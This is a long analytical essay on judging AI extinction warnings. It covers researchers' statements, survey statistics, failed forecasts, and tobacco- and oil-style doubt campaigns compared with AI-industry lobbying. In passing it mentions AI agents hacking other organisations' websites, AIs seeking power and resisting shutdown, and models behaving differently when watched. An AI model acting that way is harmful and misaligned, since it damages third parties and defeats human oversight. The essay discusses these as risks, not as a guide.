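> We would want this law even if no child had ever used a chatbot. We want it mainly because we think there is about a one in ten chance that AI will kill everyone, and tests could reveal that danger early. If you think we are wrong, you may still want someone independent to check what your children are using.

The leaflet now passes because the mother can sign for her own reason, or refuse if she dislikes the power to halt training, and the interview won't surprise her.

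The extra sentences may lead fewer people to sign. None of the tests above measured this effect, because none compared a message about children with and without an admission like this one. But Engagious found that participants supported its six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe, which suggests that many people would sign without sharing the group's fear.

The doctor passes without adding anything, since the smoker would hardly feel tricked to learn that the doctor was mainly worried about cancer. A group that fears extinction could also campaign for a ban on romantic chatbots for children without mentioning extinction, if it wants the ban for the children's sake. It would need to say more if it mainly wanted the ban as a first step towards controlling frontier models. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend roughly this kind of strategy, in which anger about present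 harms leads to testing and audit rules that also reduce catastrophic risk. They have published the strategy, but a parent who sees only the resulting advertisement won't know about it unless the advertisement mentions it.

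## Checking whether a warning is exaggerated

The mother who signed a petition about chatbots and then learned that the people who wrote it mainly feared extinction had reason to wonder what else they hadn't told her. In autumn 2026 many people were similarly suspicious of AI companies, because some of the most frightening warnings about AI came from the people building it.

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. In a post on X explaining his resignation, he wrote that both companies were racing towards superintelligence that could improve itself, and that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The post passed 150 million views within days, according to *The AI extinction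 warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026).

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems act in accordance with human goals and values), publicly agreed with him. *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) quotes a post in which Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent and says Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. He also considers the risk from existing models low. These views are consistent, though some readers found them contradictory, because the risk can be low with today's models and grow as models become more capable.

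Other researchers joined in. Samuel Marks of Anthropic wrote that more senior employees were generally more worried. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, whom Leahy and Alfour had once accused of the "loudest silence", now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10 percent or more, which he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked for "extreme caution", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on companies to coordinate and slow down. A senior Pentagon official rejected the warning, and President Trump called talk of risks to humanity a hoax.

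### What the companies might gain

Critics made three separate charges, and evidence against one of them often has no bearing on the others.

One charge is that AI companies' warnings of danger help sell their products. Michael Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, points out in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic both hope to sell shares to the public at enormous valuations, and that investors want to hear that the technology is powerful. A technology that could end civilisation can presumably do routine office work too. Serazio thinks a warning can be true and also work as an advertisement, "intentional or not", and he doesn't claim that anyone is lying.

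The distraction charge is that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm that AI is already doing. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, makes it in ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. She says that existential risk has once again displaced other dangers, citing AI systems that armies already use to kill people. In the months before Coxon resigned, AI agents from leading companies had also hacked into other organisations' websites, and a chief executive may well prefer questions about superintelligence to questions about those hacks. Before these events, Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* had reported critics who said that speculation about the future was crowding out work on discrimination, privacy and labour rights.

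The third charge is regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules that are supposed to restrain it. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI want the government to regulate the most advanced models and have independent testers examine them before release. Suppose, for illustration, that the tests cost $5 million. A company with revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.01% of it on them, while a start-up with revenue of $10 million would spend half. People who want strict rules for the sake of safety may miss this problem. In a comment on the forum post *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, the researcher Richard Ngo wrote that he had seen little sign of them thinking about how capture might make extinction more likely.

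### What Alexander's reply answers

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), Scott Alexander, who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, calls all of these stories clearly false. He argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried as those inside, that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb".

Alexander's evidence about independent experts includes a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, in which over half saw at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or something similar. He also cites Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning. He says that neither was affiliated with a major AI company, but Hinton worked for Google until 2023. Hinton resigned so that he could speak freely, which still supports Alexander's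 point. The third winner, Yann LeCun, isn't worried and runs a $3 billion AI company, so at least one founder thinks he can raise money without warning of catastrophe.

Alexander reproduces part of a 62-page strategy discussion from October 2013 in which Amodei talked about superintelligence destroying humanity. At the time, OpenAI did not exist and Amodei had no job in technology. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he told a podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety. Sam Altman also warned early. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a February 2015 blog post in which he wrote that an AI might wipe us out while pursuing some other goal, because most goals could make use of resources that humans need. Altman published the post months before he helped found OpenAI, although he was already a prominent start-up investor.

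Together these replies defeat the claim that the companies invented the fear to raise their share price. The argument that such a plot would be dumb is weaker, since companies sometimes do foolish things. But it has some force here, because a firm that tells the public its product may kill everyone invites governments to restrict it.

None of this answers Serazio, because he never said the fear was fake. A company's warning about AI can be sincere and still help sell its products. That is a reason to check the warning independently, but it isn't evidence about whether the warning is exaggerated.

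Alexander's evidence doesn't answer the charge of distraction either, since Hinton can be sincere even if newspapers drop other stories to cover his warnings. Hoes and Gilardi ran a more relevant experiment, in which reading about existential risk didn't make people less worried about immediate harms. But Shoker's complaint was about what companies choose to discuss, and a company can avoid discussing immediate harms even if the public remains worried about them.

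The charge of regulatory capture is almost entirely about the content of the rules. An executive who is afraid of AI can still ask for a law that would also ruin her smaller competitors, and she may find it easy to believe that the law is necessary. A legislator can test the charge by asking who would pay for compliance and who would choose the testers. California's SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so it is hard to describe as a favour to large firms. Even if Hinton proposed it, a licence that cost every developer the same would deserve more suspicion.

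### Five checks on a speaker

A listener can't observe what Hubinger believes, but she can look for evidence of it in what he and others have said and done. Most of this evidence is about sincerity, so it can show that a warning isn't a lie without showing that it is correct.

She can start with what the speaker said earlier, especially in private or before having anything to sell. Amodei's 2013 conversation is useful because he was talking to fellow enthusiasts and had no investors to impress. Private remarks can also show that a public warning understates what the speaker believes. Coxon says that many executives and senior researchers use calmer words with the press than among themselves. So far there is only his word for this, but emails released in a lawsuit could confirm or refute it.

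Another check is what the speaker gave up to make the warning. Coxon told the news site Axios that he left Anthropic after roughly four months, two months before his shares would have vested, and so had nothing to gain from raising its valuation. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, which could have cost him $2 million in equity. These sacrifices are strong evidence of sincerity, though resigning in public can also bring fame. They don't show that the warnings are true, since people have given up more than money for false beliefs. Company leaders give up much less when they ask for a slowdown that no law yet requires. OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had recently paused training of its most advanced models, which is a real sacrifice if the pause was long enough to delay a product.

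A listener should then check whether people with no stake in the answer agree. The mathematician Timothy Gowers, for example, has little reason to distort his view. He explains in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026) that he had always been more anxious about climate change, and that he joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because he didn't know how worried he ought to be. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop frontier development.

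Agreement is weaker evidence if everyone got the idea from the same few books, or if journalists only ask people in the industry. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, complains that the press barely questioned why Coxon and Hubinger should know best, and quotes the linguist Emily Bender on how news coverage constructs expertise. The complaint about the coverage is fair, but it would be a better argument against the warnings if outsiders mostly disagreed with them. People who dismiss the danger may also have a stake. David Sacks, who blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for calls to slow down, is a venture capitalist as well as an adviser to Trump.

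The speaker should also be able to say how the catastrophe would happen. If she says only that she has seen things inside a laboratory, her audience has nothing to examine. Hubinger fears that increasingly capable systems will improve themselves until they threaten our existence, and that nobody will know how to align them. Coxon expects AI to become capable of hacking systems and of acquiring real-world power and resources. Someone who doubts these accounts can ask why an AI would seek power, or why people couldn't switch it off. Davila Montenegro (2026), in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, adds that evidence for one step doesn't establish the rest. Evidence that an AI can carry out a major cyberattack, for example, doesn't show that it can kill everybody.

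Finally, the speaker's conduct should fit the belief. Coxon says that Anthropic understands the danger and keeps racing because it fears that other companies would be less responsible. Both a sincere person and someone looking for an excuse could reason this way. If the company would train the same models on the same schedule with the same safeguards even if it thought the risk was one in 10,000, its stated fear isn't affecting its decisions. Anthropic said in early September that it had not shared its latest model, Claude Mythos 5.1, with security organisations outside the United States, including Britain's AI Security Institute. That seems inconsistent with its warnings, though it may have had other reasons.

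By these checks, Coxon and Hubinger are very probably sincere, and so is Amodei about the danger in general. The companies do worse on conduct than on any other check. Even if Hubinger is sincere, his 10 percent is one man's judgement, and listeners need to know exactly what he was judging.

### Stating a probability honestly

Within two days of Hubinger's post, a news site ran the headline *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon* (Chen, 2026). Coxon had given no percentage, and Hubinger had put the chance at more than 10 percent within ten years, not four. The article's summary reported both men correctly, so the error came from combining their statements in the headline. Maxwell's article made smaller changes, dropping "more than" from the headline and adding "without proper safeguards", a condition Hubinger hadn't stated.

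An estimate is harder to distort in a headline if it has five parts: the event, the period, any condition, a range, and the source of the number. Hubinger's post clearly stated the event, "kill all humans", and the period. He also wrote "I personally think", which showed that the number was his own judgement. But he gave a lower limit and no upper one, so a reader can't tell whether he meant 11 percent or 60 percent.

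He also left the condition unclear, and the condition can change an estimate a great deal. Suppose a researcher thinks the risk is 10 percent if companies carry on as they are and 2 percent if governments slow them down, and she considers the two scenarios equally likely. Her overall estimate is 6 percent. She could honestly say 10, 6 or 2, as long as she explained which question she was answering.

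In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026), the software engineer Jake Gold argues that people in Hubinger's position shouldn't give numbers at all. He says most listeners who hear "10%" from Anthropic's head of alignment science will assume it is an expert estimate, but nobody has ever observed an extinction caused by AI, and no field has a record of predicting one. That is a good reason to explain where a number comes from, but a poor reason to withhold it, because vaguer words express the same guess less clearly. A "meaningful risk" could mean 1 percent to one listener and 40 percent to another. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which defends the group's surveys of AI researchers, adds that governments act on a guess about the future whether or not anyone writes it down.

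The researcher who puts the risk at 10 percent over twenty years could say this in about fifteen seconds: "I think there is about a 10 percent chance that AI will kill everyone by 2046 if companies carry on roughly as they are. It could easily be 3 or 30. That is my judgement from the arguments, and nobody has measured it." If a reporter has room for only one sentence, it should keep the event, the period and the word "think".

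### One survey, several headlines

The survey Alexander cites is one of a series AI Impacts has run since 2016. The group conducted it in 2024 and released the results in 2026. The 2023 edition, for which more details are available, shows how much a headline depends on the question asked and the statistic chosen.

AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 researchers in 2023, and 2,778 replied. It randomly gave each of them one of three versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". For the version that asked about any cause at any time, the median answer, with half of the respondents above it and half below, was 5 percent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the mean was 16.2 percent. A few very high answers can produce such a gap. If nine people say 5 percent and one says 95, the median is 5 and the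 mean is 14. A campaigner who said that AI researchers put the risk at 16 percent on average and a company that said the typical researcher puts it at 5 would both be telling the truth. IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* mistakenly called the 5 percent a mean.

Another way to report the answers is to give the share of people who answered at least 10 percent. In the 2023 results published by Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and several colleagues, that share was between 38 and 51 percent, depending on the wording.

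Respondents whose version of the question asked only about disasters from failing to control AI gave a median of 10 percent, while those asked about disasters from any cause gave 5 percent. These answers are inconsistent, because the second category includes the first. Different people answered each version, so no individual contradicted himself, but mentioning a specific cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine. The wording effect also means that "over half gave at least 10 percent" in 2024 doesn't prove that worry had grown, since one of the 2023 wordings had already produced slightly more than half.

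The phrase about disempowerment also covers outcomes other than extinction. AI Impacts admits that researchers may not have been thinking much about literal extinction, because some wrote in other outcomes. Alexander's survey therefore shows that many academics take some kind of permanent catastrophe seriously, which is enough to refute the claim that only companies do. It doesn't show that they agree with Hubinger, who was talking about the death of every human within ten years.

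*Scientific American* suggested that the survey's framing exaggerates the danger. Others suspect that worried researchers were more likely to reply. AI Impacts answers the second objection well. Its invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and people who had hardly thought about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 5 percent, the same as the whole group. Those who had thought about the subject a lot gave similar or somewhat higher numbers. But answers from people who had hardly thought about it are also weaker evidence of danger, because 5 percent may partly be what respondents write when they think something is unlikely but don't want to rule it out.

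A 2022 forecasting tournament produced much lower figures. The Forecasting Research Institute had experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record on short-term questions, try to persuade one another. The AI experts ended with a median of 3 percent for human extinction from AI by 2100, and the superforecasters with 0.38 percent. The question covered only extinction and had a deadline, so lower figures were to be expected. The superforecasters' record also doesn't settle whether higher estimates are exaggerated, because they gave AI only about a 2 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so that July.

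| Who answered | What they estimated | Statistic | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, at any time | Median | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same | Mean | 16.2% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same, through failure to control AI | Median | 10% |
| AI researchers, 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | Share giving at least 10% | Over half |
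| Audience at a Harvard event on AI risk | Extinction or severe disempowerment | Mean | 50.5% |
| AI experts in the 2022 tournament | Extinction by 2100 | Median | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | Extinction by 2100 | Median | 0.38% |

The Harvard figure comes from people who chose to attend a talk about the danger, so it is little evidence of what anyone else thinks. Changing the answer format had an even larger effect. The tournament's organisers asked another group for odds in the form "1 in X", after showing them examples of rare events such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning. This group's estimates of extinction risk were almost a million times lower than those given with the usual prompt. AI Impacts notes that this result has been found only once and that the lower estimates may not be more accurate. It is still a good reason to distrust precise comparisons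 between surveys. An honest campaigner who quotes any of these figures should say who answered, what the question was, and whether the number is a median, a mean or a share.

### Warnings that failed, and warnings nobody made

People who warn about AI often fear looking like the boy who cried wolf. If nothing terrible has happened by 2036, the public may remember that experts said AI would kill everyone and ignore them when the danger is closer. Each false alarm makes true ones less believable, as the example of the 1,000 AI systems showed. But critics also accuse people of false alarms they never raised.

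The most famous example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI held back the full version because it worried that people would use it to write fake news, spam and abuse, and to impersonate others. It called the decision an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right. Over the next nine months it released larger versions, then the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Many people now remember OpenAI as having declared a harmless text generator too dangerous to release. The caution may have been unnecessary for that model, but OpenAI hadn't predicted that GPT-2 would cause a catastrophe.

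Serazio begins his article with another supposed precedent, the open letter of March 2023 that asked laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months. He implies that the same panic is now recurring. The letter warned of profound risks but set no date for a disaster. Two months later, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* said that reducing the risk "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement gives no date or probability, so our survival so far doesn't count against it, but it has the drawback that hardly anything could.

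Some predictions about AI have failed. In 2001 the Singularity Institute, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expected its own AI to surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. In 2016 Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously outperform them within five years, but hospitals were still short of radiologists long after that. Before the 2024 elections, many officials and researchers warned of a flood of deepfakes. Meta later reported that AI-made content was less than 1 percent of the election misinformation its fact-checkers had found. Meta had an interest in reporting a low figure, but few people now claim that deepfakes decided a major election that year.

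These failures are a reason to discount predictions that confidently name a date. They don't refute an estimate like Hubinger's, because a 10 percent chance of extinction leaves a 90 percent chance that we survive. Suppose a legislator thinks the risk over the next decade is equally likely to be 10 percent or zero. If the decade passes safely, her confidence in the 10 percent figure should fall only from 50 to about 47 percent. She would learn much more by checking whether short-term forecasts came true.

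The boy who cried wolf was also lying. A shepherd who told the village there was a one in ten chance of a wolf this winter would not have to apologise if none came. But he would have to keep saying "one in ten", even when the villagers got bored. Someone who stays silent to save her credibility for a more urgent moment may be unknown to her audience when that moment comes.

A speaker whose forecast has failed by its deadline should correct it before a critic does. Hinton set a fairly good example in 2025 by identifying his mistake. He told The New York Times that he had spoken too broadly about radiologists, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. But "right direction, wrong timing" can excuse almost any failed forecast, and naming a new date would have given readers more to check.

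The engineer who predicted in 2023 that AI would kill everyone by the end of 2025 has more to take back. An adequate correction might read:

> In 2023 I said AI would kill everyone by the end of 2025. I was wrong. I thought AI systems would be doing their own research without human help by 2024, and they weren't. I now think there is about a 15 percent chance that AI kills everyone by 2040. I would lower that if companies could show that their models behave the same way whether or not anyone is watching.

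The engineer should publish this wherever the original forecast appeared and send it to anyone who repeated it. Simply changing 2025 to 2040 would hide the mistake and leave readers unable to judge whether the reasoning had improved. Coxon has an easier job, since he never said there was a 10 percent chance of extinction by 2030. He can ask the news site now to fix its headline, and if he does, fewer people will hold the claim against him in 2031.

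## Recognising a campaign to manufacture doubt

Reassurance can be as dishonest as alarm. Manufactured doubt is an organised effort to make a well-supported danger look scientifically unsettled. Cigarette makers and oil companies practised it for decades. They found that they could delay new laws for years without proving their products safe, by persuading people that scientists hadn't made up their minds. Critics now accuse some AI investors of copying the method. The accusation is hard to judge because someone who honestly doubts that AI will kill everyone can sound just like someone who professes doubt for money.

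### How the cigarette companies sold doubt

In December 1953 the heads of all but one of the major American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. According to PBS's *A Council of War*, two studies linking smoking to lung cancer had made them fear for the industry's existence. Trinity College's *Fake News* dates the meeting to 14 December and says they met the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton the next day. The firm's memo of 15 December records that the executives wanted a campaign "entirely 'pro cigarette' in nature". Another memo, of 24 December, called the link with cancer "a serious problem of public relations".

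*Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* recounts how John Hill, the head of Hill & Knowlton, convinced the tobacco executives that funding science would serve them better than avoiding it. They founded the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which Hill's firm ran for them, according to TobaccoTactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*.

The committee introduced itself on 4 January 1954 with *A Frank Statement To Cigarette Smokers* (1954), a full-page advertisement in 448 newspapers. The advertisement said that authorities disagreed about the cause of lung cancer and that there was no proof that smoking was a cause. The companies said, "We believe the products we make are not injurious to health." They promised to put people's health above every other consideration and to pay for research under a scientist of "unimpeachable integrity", advised by others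 with no stake in cigarettes.

Parts of this were defensible in 1954. Some doctors questioned the early experiments on mice, and a statistical link alone doesn't prove a cause. The main deception was the promise of an impartial inquiry, because the same executives had asked for a wholly favourable campaign three weeks earlier. *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (*JAMA*, 1995) analyses internal documents on how the companies' lawyers helped choose which projects to fund. PBS notes that after forty years and tens of millions of dollars, the committee's successor still couldn't find any proof that smoking caused any illness.

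PBS's *Addison Yeaman Memo* describes a 1963 memo by the top lawyer at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson as evidence that senior executives already knew the dangers of smoking. In 1969 another Brown & Williamson document proposed putting defensive text into cigarette advertisements. "Doubt is our product," the writer explained, because doubt was the best way to compete with the "body of fact" in the public's mind. SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal* shows that in the next passage, which people seldom quote, the writer hoped a controversy would give the company an opening to present "the real facts about smoking and health". The writer may therefore have sincerely thought that the case against cigarettes was wrong, but the plan was to establish a controversy among the public whether or not scientists were having one.

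In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, found Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds and several other companies liable (Los Angeles Times, *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*). She cleared Liggett, which had not attended the meeting at the Plaza Hotel. The defendants had argued that they kept their promise to fund research, and that the government hadn't proved they meant to defraud anyone.

### What Exxon's scientists expected

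The record on oil is unusual because it includes numerical forecasts. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), collected every known forecast of global temperature that scientists at Exxon, later ExxonMobil, reported between 1977 and 2003. The 16 forecasts came from seven internal memos and five published papers. Company scientists had modelled 12 of the forecasts, usually with academic colleagues, and had taken the other four from outside research.

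Ten of the 16 forecasts, or 63 percent, agreed with later temperatures within the margin of error. Some documents gave several forecasts for different levels of emissions, and if each graph or table is counted only once, 10 of 12 agreed, or 83 percent. On average the company's scientists expected 0.20°C of warming per decade, while academic and government models of the period gave 0.19°C. Supran and colleagues also calculated a skill score, on which 100 percent means a perfect match and zero means no better than assuming that temperatures would stay the same. The 16 forecasts averaged 67 percent, while the three that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38 and 66 percent.

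In public, Exxon stressed how little anyone knew. A 1988 internal memo recommended that it "emphasize the uncertainty" in the science. Yet its own scientists' forecasts had a margin of about 21 percent either way, which excluded zero warming. In 2015 its chief executive, Rex Tillerson, said nobody really knew how the climate would differ between 450 and 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide, because "the models simply are not that good", though a 1982 Exxon forecast implied a difference of 1.3°C. The company also used the story that scientists in the 1970s had expected an ice age, but in 1977 one of its own scientists had told its management committee to expect a period hotter than any in at least 150,000 years.

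Two of the three researchers, Geoffrey Supran and Naomi Oreskes, have given expert help in lawsuits against oil companies, and ExxonMobil disputes their conclusions. But the documents are public, so others can redo the comparison. A more serious difficulty is that Tillerson, the chief executive, may never have seen the company scientists' 1982 forecast, or may have thought it was a lucky guess. The company also let its scientists publish some of their work, so it didn't keep all of its knowledge secret. These points make it harder to prove that a particular executive lied, but they hardly excuse the company, which had paid for the research and could have asked the people who did it before telling the public that nobody knew.

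The accuracy of the forecasts matters less than the headlines made it seem, because the company's public statements would have contradicted what its scientists were telling it even if the world had not warmed.

### Signs that separate doubt from denial

*The science of spin* (Goldberg and Vandenberg, 2021) compares how doubt was manufactured by the tobacco, coal and sugar industries, the maker of the weedkiller atrazine, and the Marshall Institute, a think tank that played down global warming. It lists 28 tactics, five of which appear in every case: attacking the design of studies, recruiting reputable supporters, misrepresenting data, using exaggerated or absolute language, and influencing governments.

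The list is of limited use for detecting dishonesty because Goldberg and Vandenberg chose five organisations they already considered guilty and no honest ones for comparison. Honest groups also lobby governments, and they recruit famous supporters, as ControlAI and Soares did. Goldberg and Vandenberg acknowledge that some of the tactics have legitimate uses and that some count for more than others.

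Suppose, using made-up figures, that 10 percent of campaigns are dishonest, and that 95 percent of dishonest campaigns and 80 percent of honest ones recruit famous supporters. Learning that a campaign has famous supporters should raise the estimated chance that it is dishonest only from 10 to about 12 percent. Now suppose that private documents contradicting the public message turn up in 40 percent of dishonest campaigns and 1 percent of honest ones. Finding such a document should raise the estimate from 10 to about 82 percent.

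Private knowledge that contradicts public claims is the best sign of a campaign to manufacture doubt, but it usually comes to light late. The 1963 Brown & Williamson memo reached the public about thirty years later, after somebody stole it from a law firm. If nobody has found such a document in a young industry, that is only weak evidence of honesty.

Hidden funding is easier to discover. In the 1980s the academic J. J. Boddewyn put his name to reports on tobacco advertising bans for the International Advertising Association without mentioning his links with cigarette companies. *British American Tobacco ghost-wrote reports on tobacco advertising bans* shows that the industry helped write them. Boddewyn also agreed to testify to a committee in New Zealand for $10,000 plus business-class travel. According to *Hiding in the Shadows*, Philip Morris fought an ingredient disclosure rule in Massachusetts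 through trade associations and other businesses, which made the opposition look broader and more local than it was. Paying for research or advocacy is not dishonest in itself, but a sponsor who hides the payment probably expects that the audience would trust the message less if it knew.

Another sign is demanding a standard of proof that no evidence could meet. Scientists routinely ask for better evidence, so a single request is weak evidence of a campaign. The tobacco committee revealed its intent by asking for more proof after each new study for forty years. A listener can test for this early by asking a doubter what result would change their mind.

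The last sign is that the same experts defend unrelated products. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* records that Robert Hockett was the first scientific director of the sugar industry's research foundation, and that the tobacco committee hired him as its associate scientific director in 1954. A scientist can change jobs honestly, but when one keeps finding the evidence of harm weak, first for sugar, then for cigarettes, then for something else, the simplest explanation may be that each client wanted that conclusion.

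### The claim that AI is no longer a black box

The people who build an AI model can read every number inside it, but they generally can't say why those numbers produce a particular answer. Researchers call this the black box problem, and it is one of the main reasons to want independent tests. In late 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, told the US president that recent advances had solved the problem. In a submission to a forum on AI risk on 6 December, Martin Casado, one of the firm's partners, told senators, "Recent advances by the AI industry have now solved this problem" (*Written Statement of Martin Casado*, 2023). The firm later repeated the claim to the British Parliament.

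The claim was false. Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's team studying the insides of models, said almost any machine learning researcher should have known this. In a 2025 essay quoted by Tech Policy Press, Dario Amodei of Anthropic was still writing that developers do not understand how their own creations work. That September, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and many other institutions published *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a paper on the questions they had yet to answer.

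*Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, reports that Casado conceded when pressed that the statement wasn't true. John Carmack, a well-known programmer who had signed the letter to the president, said he hadn't proofread it. He called the statement "clearly incorrect" but added, "I don't care much about that issue". In Goldberg and Vandenberg's terms, he was a perpetuator of the claim, someone who passes on a falsehood that others produced.

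Casado admitted that his statement was false, but nobody has shown that he knew this when he made it. Lovely and a colleague therefore go too far in *Lies and deception* when they describe him as having confessed to a lie. As a busy investor, he could have heard about promising experiments and mistaken them for a solution. But he was testifying to lawmakers on a technical question, and a phone call to a specialist would have corrected him. He is at least in the position of the executive who keeps a convenient belief by never checking it.

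Casado's conduct after he learned the truth is harder to excuse. Lovely reports that he still had the claim pinned to the top of his Twitter page months later, and that neither he nor the firm replied to a request for comment. The campaigners behind *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* know of no attempt to correct the record with either government, though they oppose the firm and may have missed a private letter. If there was no such letter, the firm has left lawmakers believing something that one of its partners knows is false.

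### What opponents said about SB 1047

Andreessen Horowitz also led the opposition to SB 1047, the California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The firm said the bill required developers to prove their models "can't possibly be used" for certain dangerous purposes. The text at the time required "reasonable assurance" and stated that this did not mean full or practical certainty. The firm also said that a shutdown rule would kill open-source AI (models that anyone can download and modify). Scott Wiener, the bill's author, replied that the bill had never required developers to be able to shut down copies they no longer controlled. Y Combinator, which funds start-ups, organised a letter claiming that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. Wiener called this claim "categorically false". According to Lovely, only people who intentionally lied to the government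 faced that kind of liability.

Lovely's article is a critic's account, and the opponents can defend some of their claims better than others. Legislators amended the bill to make the limits of the shutdown rule "crystal clear", which suggests that the earlier wording could have been clearer. A founder who read that wording could honestly have feared the rule. The claim about proof is much harder to defend, because the bill explicitly ruled out the firm's reading.

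These claims spread through people with more standing than the investors. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li repeated the claim about the shutdown rule in *Fortune* without disclosing that Andreessen Horowitz had invested in her company. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, cited Li in opposing the bill, and OpenAI then cited Pelosi. A legislator who saw a leading scientist, a senior politician and a major company all oppose the bill might have counted three independent judgements, although Pelosi had relied partly on Li, and OpenAI partly on Pelosi. Li may well have believed what she wrote, but readers should still have known about the investment.

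Most of the dispute was about what the bill would do, and someone can be wrong about that without denying that AI is dangerous. Lovely names two critics, Timothy Lee and Dean Ball, whose objections he considers honest.

### Committees, commercials and influencers

In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed Leading the Future, a new super PAC that planned to spend $100 million on elections, according to Fortune (2025). A super PAC is an American political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. NOTUS reported that the group and its affiliates raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. They still had about $31 million available in July 2026, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

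Leading the Future says openly that it supports candidates who favour the AI industry and opposes those it thinks are holding the industry back, and it names its main donors in public filings. But voters who see its advertisements may not learn any of this. The Texas Tribune (2026) found that AI-funded groups were running advertisements in Texas that never mentioned AI. Somebody who chose a candidate because of such an advertisement might feel misled on learning that its sponsors wanted lighter rules for AI, just as the mother did about the petition on chatbots. Groups that want stricter rules have also spent money on Texas candidates, and they owe voters the same candour.

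The network's nonprofit arm, Build American AI, runs advertisements about policy. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) describes its main aim as federal rather than state regulation. Citation Needed, a project that tracks this spending, lists the funds of an affiliated nonprofit as undisclosed.

In April 2026 a marketing agency offered lifestyle influencers $5,000 per video to talk about China and AI, according to *The Influence Machine*, which draws on reporting by *WIRED*. Build American AI supplied the brief, which included sample scripts about China taking American jobs. The agency sought out women with left-leaning audiences and did not disclose who was paying. A Republican operative answered *WIRED*'s questions on the group's behalf. Viewers should know who is paying, even though many people sincerely worry about China and the group's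 opponents also pay video makers.

The scripts warned viewers that China would win the AI race, rather than claiming that AI was safe. People who are anxious about losing a race are less likely to want their own side to slow down. A senator can make this argument honestly under her own name, but viewers who mistake a paid script for a friend's opinion have no reason to look for the other side.

| Case | Private knowledge contradicting the claim | Hidden funding | Impossible demand for proof | Experts who defend unrelated products |
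|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim that the black box problem was solved | Not shown | No, the firm used its own name | Unclear: Casado complained of "minimal or no data" without saying what would be enough | Not shown |
| Claims about SB 1047 | Not shown, though the text was public | Partly: Li did not disclose the investment | No | Not shown |
| Leading the Future and Build American AI | Not shown | Yes for the influencer videos, no for the super PAC's main donors | No | Not shown |

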